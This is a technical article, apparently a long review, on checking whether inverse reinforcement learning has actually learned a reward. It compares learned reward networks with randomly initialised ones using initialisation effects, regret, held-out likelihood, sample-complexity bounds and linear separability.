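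Other statistics can depend heavily on the scheme. Suppose a researcher uses the standard deviation of the rewards as the statistic, and starts training from He weights but draws the null distribution from the PyTorch default. Before any training, the He network would already have a higher standard deviation than almost every random draw, so the p-value would be about as small as N allows. Matching the schemes removes this error, but a high standard deviation would still be weak evidence of learning. A default network's rewards vary so little at first that almost any training would increase their spread, including training on meaningless demonstrations.

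Even a statistic that ignores scale can be sensitive to the biases or the output function. Some reward networks end in tanh, which limits the output to between −1 and 1. This hardly changes the small outputs of a default network, but it compresses the larger outputs of a He network. The random draws should therefore match every detail of the network's starting state, including the scaling of its inputs. A mismatch could also mislead a classifier trained to tell learned rewards from random ones.

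### Random networks are not random functions

A network's reward is a weighted sum of the activities in its last hidden layer. If that layer is wide, the sum has many small, independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the reward of a state is then approximately normal across random draws of the weights, and the rewards of several states are approximately jointly normal. In the limit of infinite width, the network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is determined by its means and covariances. The means are zero, and the covariance between the rewards of two states depends on how similar their hidden-layer activities are.

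The similarity of two input vectors can be measured by the cosine ρ of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After a wide layer of random weights and a ReLU, without biases, the similarity becomes

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π

Suppose the descriptions of the ten cells are perpendicular to one another. The similarity between any two cells rises from 0 to 0.32 after the first hidden layer and to 0.49 after the second, so the correlation between their rewards is 0.49. About half of the variance is therefore an offset that all ten cells share, which has no effect on behaviour. The remaining differences between cells have a standard deviation of 1.0 under the He scheme, 0.5 under Xavier and 0.07 under the PyTorch default. A maximum-entropy agent with a He reward would typically enter its favourite cell about 22 times as often as its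 least favourite, compared with only about 1.2 times as often with a PyTorch default reward.

An untrained network gives similar rewards to states with similar descriptions. If two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, the correlation between their rewards is 0.92, and the rewards typically differ by 40% as much as those of two cells with perpendicular descriptions. When the inputs are positions or joint angles, the reward therefore varies smoothly across states. Raw observations can be even more alike, for example when most of an image never changes. If all ten descriptions had a similarity of 0.99 to one another, the standard deviation of the reward across cells would fall to 0.14 under the He scheme and 0.009 under the PyTorch default.

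Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured this preference for simple functions. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and scored the outputs by their frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compressed. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Uniform, Gaussian and long-tailed weights gave similar results. The same architecture can compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling almost never produces. In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reported a related bias towards compressible functions.

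An untrained network's preference for simple functions depends on its architecture. With tanh or sine activations, Teney and colleagues found that complexity rose dramatically with depth and with larger weights, so for those networks the initialisation scheme affects both the shape and the scale of the random rewards. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the functions simple at any depth. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless. Their experiments mostly used small networks, many with only two inputs, so the results apply most directly to small reward networks.

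A smooth or simple reward is therefore no evidence of training. Smoothness also makes accidental agreement with the true reward much more likely. In a simplified example, the true reward on a 7 × 7 grid rises steadily towards one corner, and an untrained network's reward is also a straight slope, but in a random direction. The correlation between the two rewards is the cosine of the angle between their slopes. One in six random slopes lies within 30 degrees of the true direction, which gives a correlation above 0.87 and an EPIC distance below 0.26. If the 49 cells had independent random rewards, a correlation that high would practically never occur.

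### What survives training

Teney and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the complexity of networks before and after training. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained and the trained function. Ramasinghe and colleagues had earlier concluded that the starting function influences the trained one, because networks that started with high frequencies learned high frequencies better. Teney and colleagues dispute this because when they started training from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, the result was not complex.

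This dispute is about the general character of the function. The rewards of particular states can still depend on the particular random start, as in the ten-cell example, where the demonstrations determined only that cell 7 ranked first. Wide networks allow a more exact account. Small changes to a very large number of weights can add up to a large change in the output, so training can fit the data while every weight stays close to its starting value. In this lazy regime the output depends almost linearly on the weight changes, and the learned reward is

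r(s) = r₀(s) + Σ K(s, s′)E(s′)

Here r₀ is the initial reward, and the sum runs over all states s′. E(s′) is the error signal at s′, added up over training and multiplied by the step size. In maximum-entropy IRL, this signal is the demonstrator's visits to s′ minus the model's. K(s, s′) measures how strongly a weight update that raises r(s′) also raises r(s). It is the product of the derivatives of r(s) and r(s′) with respect to each weight, summed over all weights. If the error signals are close to zero at every state that resembles s, the sum is small and r(s) stays close to r₀(s).

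In the ten-cell example, we can calculate how much of the initial reward remains after training. If the cells' descriptions are perpendicular vectors of equal length, K has one value, a, when s and s′ are the same cell and a smaller value, b, when they are different. Because the error signals sum to zero, each cell's reward changes by (a − b) times its own error. A wide network therefore behaves like the table of ten numbers, but with a different step size.

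Suppose the demonstrator always enters cell 7. The reward of every other cell j then falls at a rate proportional to p(j), and therefore to exp r(j), so exp(−r(j)) rises at the same rate for all nine cells. If the ten rewards start close together, the model predicts cell 7 with probability 0.99 once that cell's reward is about 6.8 above the others. By then, the differences among the other nine rewards have shrunk only to about half their original size.

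After training from the PyTorch default, these leftover differences have a standard deviation of about 0.035, which is negligible next to a gap of 6.8. After training from He weights, the standard deviation is roughly 0.5. A small initial scale therefore gives a cleaner learned reward, but the ranking of the nine cells is random in both cases, so a rank-based statistic would not distinguish the two rewards.

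Real networks often leave the lazy regime, particularly if they are narrow or their initial outputs are small compared with the rewards they must learn. Their hidden layers then change substantially, and the initial function may be hard to recognise in the trained one. But the rewards they assign to states far from the data can still depend on the random initialisation.

A researcher who has saved a network's initial weights can test whether the learned reward retains any trace of the initialisation. The researcher canonicalises the learned reward and the network's own initial reward, computes the correlation between them, and then does the same for the learned reward and each of N freshly drawn random rewards. If no trace of the initialisation survived training, the network's initial reward would be statistically no different from the fresh ones, and the rank of its correlation among theirs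 would give a p-value.

Subtracting the initial reward to remove the leftover overcorrects. In the ten-cell example, cells that started higher also fell further, so subtraction leaves about half of the initial pattern with its sign reversed. Averaging the rewards of several networks trained from different seeds (the numbers that determine all the random choices in a run) works better, because the leftovers from independent starts tend to cancel while whatever the demonstrations determine stays.

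Agreement between seeds can also help show whether a reward was learned. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, adapted AIRL to people who plan only a limited number of steps ahead, using data from simulated pedestrian crossing and highway driving. They trained their model with three seeds and used the agreement between runs to help decide how long to train the component that estimates how far ahead a person plans in each state. Researchers can compare learned rewards in a similar way. If the rewards from two seeds have a correlation of 0.8, and each is the sum of a shared part and independent noise with the same variance in both runs, then about four fifths of each reward's variance is shared. Untrained networks from different seeds have a correlation of zero on average, so this agreement would probably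 come from training. However, smooth functions can agree by chance and two seeds give only one correlation, so researchers should compare it with the spread of correlations between pairs of untrained networks. If all the runs use the same initialisation scheme, their agreement also doesn't show whether another scheme would have led to the same reward.

### Evidence from trained reward models

The most direct evidence on initialisation comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, where a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and a network learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, studied initialisation in grids of 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and a simulated human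 preferred clips in which the agent stayed closer to the goal.

Maps of the initial rewards were "patchy", with peaks in arbitrary places, and changed from one seed to the next. Trained agents performed much better when the random slopes of their initial reward happened to favour the goal than when those slopes were misleading.

Verma and Kambhampati addressed this by flattening the initial function without setting the weights to zero. After the agent had explored for 15 episodes without rewards, they trained the network to output the same constant for every state the agent had visited, and then began learning from preferences. On the smaller grid they compared this method with Xavier, orthogonal, all-zero and all-one weights, averaging three runs each. Their method performed best and varied less between runs than any other except all-zero weights, which performed consistently badly. (All-one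 weights have a related defect. Every unit in a hidden layer computes the same value and receives the same gradient, so the layer acts like a single unit.) On the larger grid, their method also did better than He weights.

With three runs per scheme, the ranking is only suggestive. The results may overstate the effect for IRL, because in preference learning the initial reward also guides the agent's early behaviour, and the human can compare only what the agent has done. When IRL uses a fixed set of demonstrations, the initial reward can't change them. It can still affect adversarial methods such as AIRL, because the discriminator learns by comparing the demonstrator's transitions with those of a policy that the early rewards helped to train.

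Flattening also changes the null distribution. If a researcher flattens a network before training it, every random network in the comparison needs the same flattening on the same states. Otherwise the researcher would mistake the effects of flattening for effects of the demonstrations.

A flat initial reward function is not enough if the network cannot learn from it. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, pre-trained reward networks on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, all labelled with zero, the lowest possible reward. The agent then trained briefly before any feedback arrived. When a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk using numerical ratings as feedback, the method reached an average score of 931 over five seeds, compared with 363 for the same algorithm without it. This difference reflects both the initialisation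 and the agent's early training, and either one alone did worse than the two together.

Since the pre-training teaches the network to output zero, one of their ablations produced the same output directly by setting all weights and biases to zero. Performance became significantly worse. The two networks computed almost the same function on the pre-training data, but only the pre-trained one had varied hidden units that later training on feedback could use. The gradient argument above predicts this failure, since a network with all-zero weights can learn only a constant.

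In another ablation, Muslimani and Taylor replaced the 50,000 real transitions with random numbers of the same dimension. Final performance was again significantly lower than with real transitions, probably because a network trained to output zero on arbitrary inputs may not output zero on the states the agent visits. A network's behaviour on random inputs may therefore reveal little about the reward an agent would receive, so researchers should compare random and learned rewards on realistic transitions.

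*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared two standard schemes on a larger scale. It covers eight kinds of intrinsic reward, a bonus that encourages an agent to explore, for example by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. The networks that compute these bonuses started from either orthogonal weights or PyTorch's default uniform weights, while the initialisation of the agent's policy stayed fixed. The experiments used Super Mario Bros and a grid task where the agent has to find a key and open a door, with ten seeds and ten million steps per run.

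They conclude that orthogonal weights help most intrinsic rewards by raising average returns and reducing the variation between runs. But in their list of the best settings, orthogonal weights come out ahead for seven of the eight rewards in the grid task and only two of the eight in Super Mario Bros. That total, nine of sixteen, is about what chance would produce. The text and the list are also inconsistent about one reward in the grid task, random network distillation (RND). The results suggest that the better scheme depends on the environment, and they don't establish a general advantage for either scheme.

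RND also shows how much the inputs matter. It trains one network to imitate another whose random weights never change, and it uses the imitation error, which is large in unfamiliar states, as the bonus. This works only if the random network's outputs differ noticeably between states. In Super Mario Bros, RND scored zero when the researchers only divided the pixel values by 255, but it succeeded when they subtracted each input's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to random networks whose outputs carry very little information about unnormalised inputs. In the ten-cell calculation, too, a random network barely distinguishes between states whose descriptions have a similarity of 0.99.

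## Do the demonstrations score better under the learned reward than under random ones?

The most direct way to check a learned reward is to use it to score the demonstrations it was learned from. If the reward captures the demonstrator's goal, the demonstrations should earn a high return compared with other ways the agent could have acted. Some random rewards also pass this check by chance, and how many do depends on the network's inputs and where the goal lies.

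### The feasible set is a cone

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split Ng and Russell's optimality condition into one inequality for each state i and each action a that the demonstrator doesn't take there:

F · R ≥ 0, where F = (P_π(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_π)⁻¹

Here P_π(i) and P_a(i) are row i of the two transition matrices. Each entry of F is the extra discounted time the agent spends in one state if it always follows the demonstrator's policy instead of taking action a once and then following the policy. F · R is therefore the return the agent would lose by taking action a once.

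A problem with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) inequalities. The ten-cell example has 90, but the agent's starting cell makes no difference, so they reduce to nine, one for each cell other than 7.

Each inequality still holds if we multiply R by a positive number, and if two rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so does their sum. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities therefore form a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward. A random reward passes the test if it falls inside this cone, so a narrower cone makes the test harder to pass.

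*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with a grid of white and shaded cells, where the reward has only two weights, w₀ for white cells and w₁ for shaded ones. The inequalities for the optimal policy reduce to w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, so the penalty for a shaded cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. The rewards that satisfy both inequalities form a 21.5-degree wedge in the plane of the two weights. If both weights are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, every direction is equally likely, so about 6% of random rewards fall in the wedge.

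### How often does a random reward pass?

In the ten-cell example, independent random rewards pass one time in ten, because that is how often cell 7 gets the highest reward. A network that receives one-hot labels (ten inputs, with a 1 for the current cell and 0 for the others) also passes one time in ten, averaged over its initial weights. Its rewards are correlated, but every cell is still equally likely to come first, because swapping two cells only swaps two sets of first-layer weights with the same distribution.

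The rate changes completely if the input is the cell's position. Untrained networks tend to compute simple functions, such as nearly straight lines, which have their maximum at one end of the row. A ReLU network without biases that receives the cell number computes an exactly straight line, because doubling the input doubles the output. The reward of cell j is then j times the reward of cell 1. Cell 10 ranks first if cell 1's reward is positive, and cell 1 ranks first if its reward is negative, so a goal at either end passes in half of all draws and a goal at cell 7 never passes. Small biases bend the line slightly, so a goal at either end passes a little less than half the time and a goal at cell 7 passes rarely.

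The pass rate depends even on where zero sits in the cell numbering. If the researcher centres the cell numbers on zero, a bias-free network with one hidden layer has an independent slope on each side of the centre. In a quarter of draws, the reward falls away from the centre on both sides, so one of the two middle cells ranks first. The pass rate for each end cell therefore drops from a half to three eighths.

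When the input is the position, a pass for a goal at cell 10 is therefore very weak evidence that training changed the reward, but a pass for a goal at cell 7 is strong evidence.

Observing the demonstrator in a second environment makes the test stricter. Suppose someone closes cell 7 and the demonstrator goes to cell 2 instead. To fit both choices, an independent random reward must rank cell 7 first and cell 2 second, which happens one time in 90. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to determine a non-constant reward up to scale and a constant shift.

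### Reward compatibility: measuring the demonstrator's regret

The inequalities don't distinguish small violations from large ones. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give the example of a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake fails the inequalities, and so does one that assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake, but the first is a much better account of the choice.

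They replace the yes-or-no condition with the demonstrator's regret:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

The demonstrator's regret under a candidate reward r is J*(r) − J_E(r), where J*(r) is the highest return any policy can earn under r and J_E(r) is the demonstrator's return. In the muffin example, the regret is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. The feasible set consists of the rewards with zero regret. A threshold Δ turns IRL into a classification problem, in which a reward counts as compatible if its regret is at most Δ.

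Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without any reward until it has enough data to plan well for any reward. For each candidate reward, it then estimates J* by planning and J_E by averaging the return of the demonstrations, and compares the difference with the threshold. The same exploration data works for the learned reward and all the random ones.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated regret is within ε of its true value, so the algorithm correctly classifies every reward whose regret differs from Δ by more than ε. Lazzati and colleagues assume a task with a fixed number of steps, a single starting state, bounded rewards and freedom to explore. The environment must also have either a manageable number of states or transitions and rewards that are linear in known features. In the linear case, the amount of data required does not grow with the number of states.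 Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the entire feasible set, by contrast, can require observing the demonstrator at least once in every state.

Without exploration, the guarantee fails even with unlimited demonstrations. In one counterexample, the demonstrator has two actions and always takes the same one, so nobody has seen where the other leads. If it leads to a rewarding state, the demonstrator's regret is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Both cases produce the same demonstrations, so for such datasets Lazzati and colleagues estimate the lowest and highest regret consistent with the observed transitions.

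Regret needs no canonicalisation for shaping or redistribution, because neither changes the difference between two policies' returns. But doubling the reward doubles the regret. In the ten-cell example, the regret is ten times the gap between the highest reward and the reward of cell 7. With a threshold of 2, and with two hidden layers and perpendicular cell descriptions as before, about 13% of random networks with He weights pass. About 88% pass with PyTorch's default weights, because those networks produce small rewards.

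Lazzati and colleagues also consider the ratio J_E/J*, which doesn't depend on the reward's scale but changes when we add a constant to the reward. Dividing the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns gives a measure that neither rescaling the reward nor adding a constant changes. This scaled regret runs from 0 for an optimal demonstrator to 1 for the worst possible one. For a constant reward it is 0/0, which a researcher should count as a failure.

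### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The exact inequalities don't work when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The demonstrator in the earlier example enters cell 7 with probability 0.91 and each other cell with probability 0.01. This policy is exactly optimal only if all ten cells have the same reward. Constant rewards therefore satisfy the inequalities, while every informative reward, including the correct one, violates them.

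In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let the researcher declare how far from optimal each demonstrator may be. Each declaration defines a set of acceptable rewards, and the method keeps only the rewards in every set. Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge this joint set, so it cannot raise the chance pass rate. They prove that the joint set can come close to an optimal demonstrator's feasible set, even if no optimal demonstrator was observed, provided that the imperfect ones cover enough of the environment. The method relies on correct declarations, because an overly strict one would exclude the true reward. Normalising rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 also leaves the constant reward in the joint set.

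Tolerating mistakes can also favour the wrong reward. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator's scaled regret under it is 0.09, because 9% of the moves miss cell 7. A reward of 1 for cell 7, 0.99 for cell 2 and −50 for the rest gives a lower scaled regret, 0.08, because its wide range makes the mistakes look small. The highest scaled regret this demonstrator can have under any reward that ranks cell 7 first is 0.09. Every random reward that ranks cell 7 first therefore does at least as well as the correct one, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.10 for independent rewards.

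### Predicting demonstrations that training did not use

When demonstrators are imperfect, likelihood is a better statistic because it also measures whether a reward predicts how often each mistake occurs. The test has four steps.

1. Set aside some of the demonstrations before training.
2. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for the learned reward and for each random reward.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability that each policy gives to the demonstrator's choices in the unseen demonstrations.
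4. Rank the learned reward's score among those of the random rewards.

In the ten-cell example, the correct reward at the right scale has an expected score of −0.50 per move. The reward that also favours cell 2 reaches only −1.08 at its best scale, because it predicts that the demonstrator will enter cell 2 almost as often as cell 7. The zero reward predicts a uniform choice and scores −2.30. To match the correct reward, a random one would have to give cell 7 a value about 4.5 higher than any other cell's. This is very unlikely under He initialisation, because the rewards of different cells have a standard deviation of about 1.

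Testing on unseen demonstrations prevents a learned reward from scoring well just by memorising chance patterns in its training data. Suppose a demonstrator with no goal makes 20 random moves. By chance, it will visit some cells more often than others, and a network trained on these moves will learn to favour those cells. The network would then score higher than most untrained networks on the same 20 moves, but would have no advantage on the next 20.

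A learned reward can also score badly because its scale is too large. If all the training moves happen to enter cell 7, training can push the total probability of the other nine cells down to 10⁻¹². If 9% of the unseen moves enter those cells, the expected score is about −2.7, worse than the zero reward's. A researcher can correct for this by fitting one non-negative scale factor per reward on a separate validation set, as long as the random rewards get the same adjustment.

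Shaping and redistribution change neither this score nor the regret. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies them as the only ambiguity left in the reward when the demonstrator's choices are random to a known degree.

Likelihood and regret are closely related. For demonstrators who value randomness, Lazzati and colleagues suggest adding the policy's entropy to its return before calculating the regret. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this regret is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's paths and the model's. The KL divergence is the expected gap between the best possible log-likelihood and the model's. With finite data, likelihood and regret still agree if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise they can differ, because a lucky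 transition raises the demonstrator's return without making their choices any more probable.

The likelihood test also shows whether an inferred reward predicts what a particular system will do. Evaluations of IRL often start from a known true reward, train a policy on the inferred one, and measure how much true reward the policy earns. This shows whether the inferred reward is good for learning the task, but not whether it predicts the system's behavior. A reward for winning at chess could train a strong player but would predict a beginner's moves badly. If exact planning is impractical, a researcher could train policies on the inferred reward from many starting conditions, combine them into one distribution over actions in each state, and compare that distribution with the system's choices.

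### Uninformative rewards that pass

The zero reward passes both the inequalities and the unscaled regret test, and it can also rank well by likelihood. In the ten-cell example, about two thirds of random rewards from He networks score below it if they are not rescaled, because confident wrong predictions lower the likelihood more than uniform ones do. As a control, the learned reward should also have to predict the unseen moves better than a uniform policy does.

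For the inequalities, the corresponding control is a strict margin. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that every feasible reward consists of shaping by a value function plus penalties for actions that the demonstrator never takes. The margin comes from the penalties. If they are all zero, only shaping remains and every policy is optimal, whereas if they are all positive, only the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

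Ng and Russell's original algorithm maximises the margin between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over all states, with a penalty on the total size of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses the same objective to pick a non-trivial reward from the feasible set. Komanduru and Honorio instead require F · R ≥ 1 in every inequality and choose the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the ten-cell example, their rule gives cell 7 a reward of exactly 1 and every other cell 0.

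A positive margin can still be too small to be useful. If cell 7 has a reward of 1 and cell 2 has 0.99, an agent that stays in cell 2 loses only 0.1 of a possible return of 10. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could easily settle on that policy. Lazzati and colleagues point out that even when the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under a reward, other policies that are nearly optimal under it can perform badly under the true reward. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check that every policy whose return is within the expected planning error of the optimum behaves much like the demonstrator.

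A reward that only marks the demonstrated states is harder to detect. Suppose a demonstrator crosses a room to a door, and the learned reward gives 1 to every spot on the path and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator collects the maximum at every step and has no regret, but an agent that stops halfway also collects the maximum at every step. New demonstrations from the same starting point follow the same path. This reward will probably predict them better than a random one does, because it at least predicts that the demonstrator will stay on the path.

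Starting the new demonstrations elsewhere exposes the problem. From a point beside the old path, the demonstrator would head straight for the door, while an agent with the path-marking reward would join the path at the nearest spot and could stay there. Requiring a margin also helps in this example, since the path-marking reward makes stopping on the path as good as continuing. A margin doesn't help against a reward that marks each demonstrated action, such as AIRL's log π(a | s). New starts don't help either if the demonstrations covered the relevant states, because that reward can then predict the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. Only a change in the transition probabilities would then distinguish it from a reward for reaching the door.

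Lazzati and colleagues found that action-marking rewards are hard to avoid when the only data comes from a deterministic demonstrator. If a reward must make the demonstrator optimal no matter where the unseen actions lead, it has to give the demonstrator's action the highest immediate reward in every visited state. A positive threshold allows other rewards but raises the worst-case regret.

### How many demonstrations does the test need?

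The p-value from the ranking is valid with any number of unseen demonstrations, but real learning is harder to detect with only a few. In the ten-cell example, the correct reward beats the uniform policy by an average of 1.80 per move, with a standard deviation of 1.29. Over ten unseen moves, the expected advantage is 18, with a standard deviation of about 4, so ten moves are nearly always enough to show that the correct reward is better than the zero reward.

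Estimating the regret itself takes much more data. For M rewards with values between 0 and 1, chosen independently of the demonstrations, the argument that Lazzati and colleagues use requires

(2H²/ε²) ln(4M/δ)

demonstrations of H steps each. With ten steps, an error of at most 1 and a 5% failure probability, this comes to about 880 demonstrations for one reward and 2,260 for a thousand. Adding 999 random rewards to the comparison therefore costs less than three times as much data. But the formula doesn't apply to a learned reward and the demonstrations that trained it, because they are not independent. A bound that covers every possible reward at once, including rewards that change from step to step, requires about 140,000 demonstrations in the same example. Setting aside some demonstrations avoids this cost.

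Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the sharpest bounds on how many demonstrations it takes to learn a good reward. They study maximum-entropy IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier bounds on the excess risk shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations. They prove a bound that shrinks as 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly.

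Under those conditions, the expected KL divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. The ten-cell example has nine free weights, because adding the same constant to every weight has no effect. If each demonstration is a single move, the expected loss of log-likelihood after 100 moves is roughly 9/200, or 0.045, far smaller than the advantage of 1.80 over the uniform policy.

The individual rewards are much less certain than this suggests. After 100 moves, the demonstrator has entered each of the other nine cells only about once, so the estimated gap between such a cell and cell 7 has a standard error of about 1. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes about 10,000 moves. The theorem's error measure gives little weight to differences the demonstrations barely constrain, so it can be small while these rewards are still inaccurate. The theorem also applies only above a minimum sample size, which in this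 example is about 12,000 moves multiplied by an unspecified constant.

These rates come from theory alone and assume fixed features. They would apply to a network that trains only its last layer, but not to one whose features change during training. For a network with changing features, a researcher can train on increasingly large subsets of the demonstrations and plot the likelihood of held-out demonstrations. If the curve is still rising at the full dataset, more demonstrations would probably improve the reward's predictions.

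## Are learned and random rewards linearly separable?

Two groups of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one group on each side. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In general, it is the set of points x where w · x = c, where w is a list of coefficients and c is an offset. If c is zero, the hyperplane passes through the origin.

For reward functions, "linearly separable" can refer to three comparisons. In feature space, each point is an action, and a hyperplane separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives. In output space, each point is a reward function, represented by its values on a fixed set of transitions, and a hyperplane separates learned rewards from random ones. In weight space, each point is a reward network, represented by its weights, and a hyperplane separates trained networks from untrained ones.

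### Feature space: the demonstrator's actions against the alternatives

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) connect separability to the feasible set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A list of features φ(s, a) describes each action in each state, and the reward at step h is the weighted sum θ_h · φ(s, a). For each step, they take the states the demonstrator can reach and put the features of its actions there in one collection and the features of all other actions there in another. Proposition 3.1 states that if no hyperplane separates the two collections at any step, the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

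Suppose the only feature of a move in the ten-cell example is the number of the cell it enters. The demonstrator's move has the value 7, and the other moves have the values 1 to 6 and 8 to 10. A hyperplane on a number line is a single cut-off, which can't separate 7 from the numbers on both sides of it. The possible rewards are multiples of the cell number, so a positive weight makes cell 10 the best and a negative weight makes cell 1 the best. Cell 7 is optimal only if the weight is zero, which makes all the cells equally good. If we add the square of the cell number as a second feature, the ten points lie on a parabola, and a straight line can separate the point for cell 7 from the others. For example, the reward 14j − j² for entering cell j is highest at cell 7.

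The argument for the proposition works backwards from the last step. Only the immediate reward matters there, so the demonstrator's action must have the highest weighted sum of features of any action in that state. If only zero weights achieve this, the last step contributes no reward. The step before it is then effectively the last one, and the same argument applies.

However, this argument compares actions within each state, whereas the proposition pools the features from all the states the demonstrator can reach. Suppose a task has one step and one feature. In one state, the feature is 0.3 for the demonstrator's action and 0.1 for the alternative, and in another state the values are 0.9 and 0.7. A weight of 1 makes the demonstrator optimal in both states, yet no cut-off separates 0.3 and 0.9 from 0.1 and 0.7. Pooling is safe when every state offers the same options, as in the ten-cell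 example. In general, the researcher should subtract each alternative's features from those of the demonstrator's action in the same state, and check whether a hyperplane through the origin can have all these differences on one side.

Constant rewards also stay in the feasible set if the features can express them. In a linear MDP, the main setting that Lazzati and colleagues study, the features can always do so because the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the same features and must add up to 1.

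Komanduru and Honorio use a hyperplane through the origin from the start. Their points are the vectors F from the optimality inequalities. They distinguish three kinds of IRL problem:

- No hyperplane through the origin has all the vectors on one side, so no nonzero reward explains the policy.
- Such a hyperplane exists, but it always contains at least one of the vectors. Some nonzero rewards then make the policy optimal, but never strictly better than every alternative.
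- Some hyperplane has all the vectors strictly on one side. Infinitely many rewards then explain the policy, and at least one makes it strictly optimal.

Constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities, so a problem can lack a hyperplane only if we exclude them. This would happen with a demonstrator that visits all ten cells in a fixed cycle, because every cell must then have the same reward. If the demonstrator instead goes to cell 7 from odd-numbered cells and to cell 2 from even-numbered ones, cells 7 and 2 must have equal rewards, so the policy can be optimal but not strictly optimal. The usual demonstrator, which always goes to cell 7, allows strict separation.

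Komanduru and Honorio measure the strength of strict separation by a number β. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R, whose absolute values sum to 1, satisfies F · R ≥ β > 0 for every F. In the ten-cell example, β reaches its maximum of 1 when the reward is 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extends the definition to continuous states and notes that any problem with a strictly optimal solution is β-strictly separable for some β above zero.

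The size of β matters when the researcher has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio prove that their method finds a reward that works under the true probabilities if no entry of any estimated F is wrong by more than β/2. If β is zero, even a tiny error can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. The number of samples they prove sufficient grows as 1/β². For the ten cells, with γ = 0.9, β = 1, a 5% failure probability and at least a one-in-ten chance of reaching each cell in one step, their formula gives about 4.8 billion samples. Trying each move once is enough to learn everything in this environment, so the bound is useful mainly for showing how the difficulty grows.

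Separability in feature space is not evidence that a network has learned anything, because an untrained network can pass the same test. A reward network's output is a weighted sum of the activities in its last hidden layer, so a researcher could use those activities as the features. In an untrained network with 64 hidden units, the ten cells are then ten points in 64 dimensions. If the cells have perpendicular descriptions, these points are almost always linearly independent, so some choice of output weights gives cell 7 a reward of 1 and every other cell 0. To compare learned rewards with random ones, a researcher has to use the rewards or the networks themselves as the points.

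### Output space: learned rewards against random ones

To compare whole reward functions, a researcher evaluates every network on the same set of transitions and treats each network's list of rewards as one point. The set should cover all realistic transitions, as Gleave and colleagues recommend for EPIC.

However, broad coverage can also make learned rewards harder to separate from random ones, because it includes transitions in states the demonstrations don't cover. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) shows that leading maximum-entropy IRL methods learn rewards that overfit to the demonstrations and provide little meaningful reward in those states, so these transitions can add noise to the learned points.

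A classifier whose hyperplane passes through the origin can have a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on learned and random rewards) of at most 75%. Flipping the sign of every weight in a network's output layer, and of the output bias if there is one, changes the reward R to −R. Common initialisation schemes are equally likely to produce a weight and its negative, so an untrained network is as likely to compute −R as R. Because R and −R lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane, half of all random rewards fall on the side that the classifier labels "learned". Even if it classifies every learned reward correctly, its balanced accuracy is only (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%.

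Canonicalisation and scaling preserve this symmetry, but an output function that allows only positive rewards breaks it. If a hyperplane through the origin scores well above 75% on a large set of new networks, the researcher should therefore look for an asymmetry in how the untrained networks produce their outputs.

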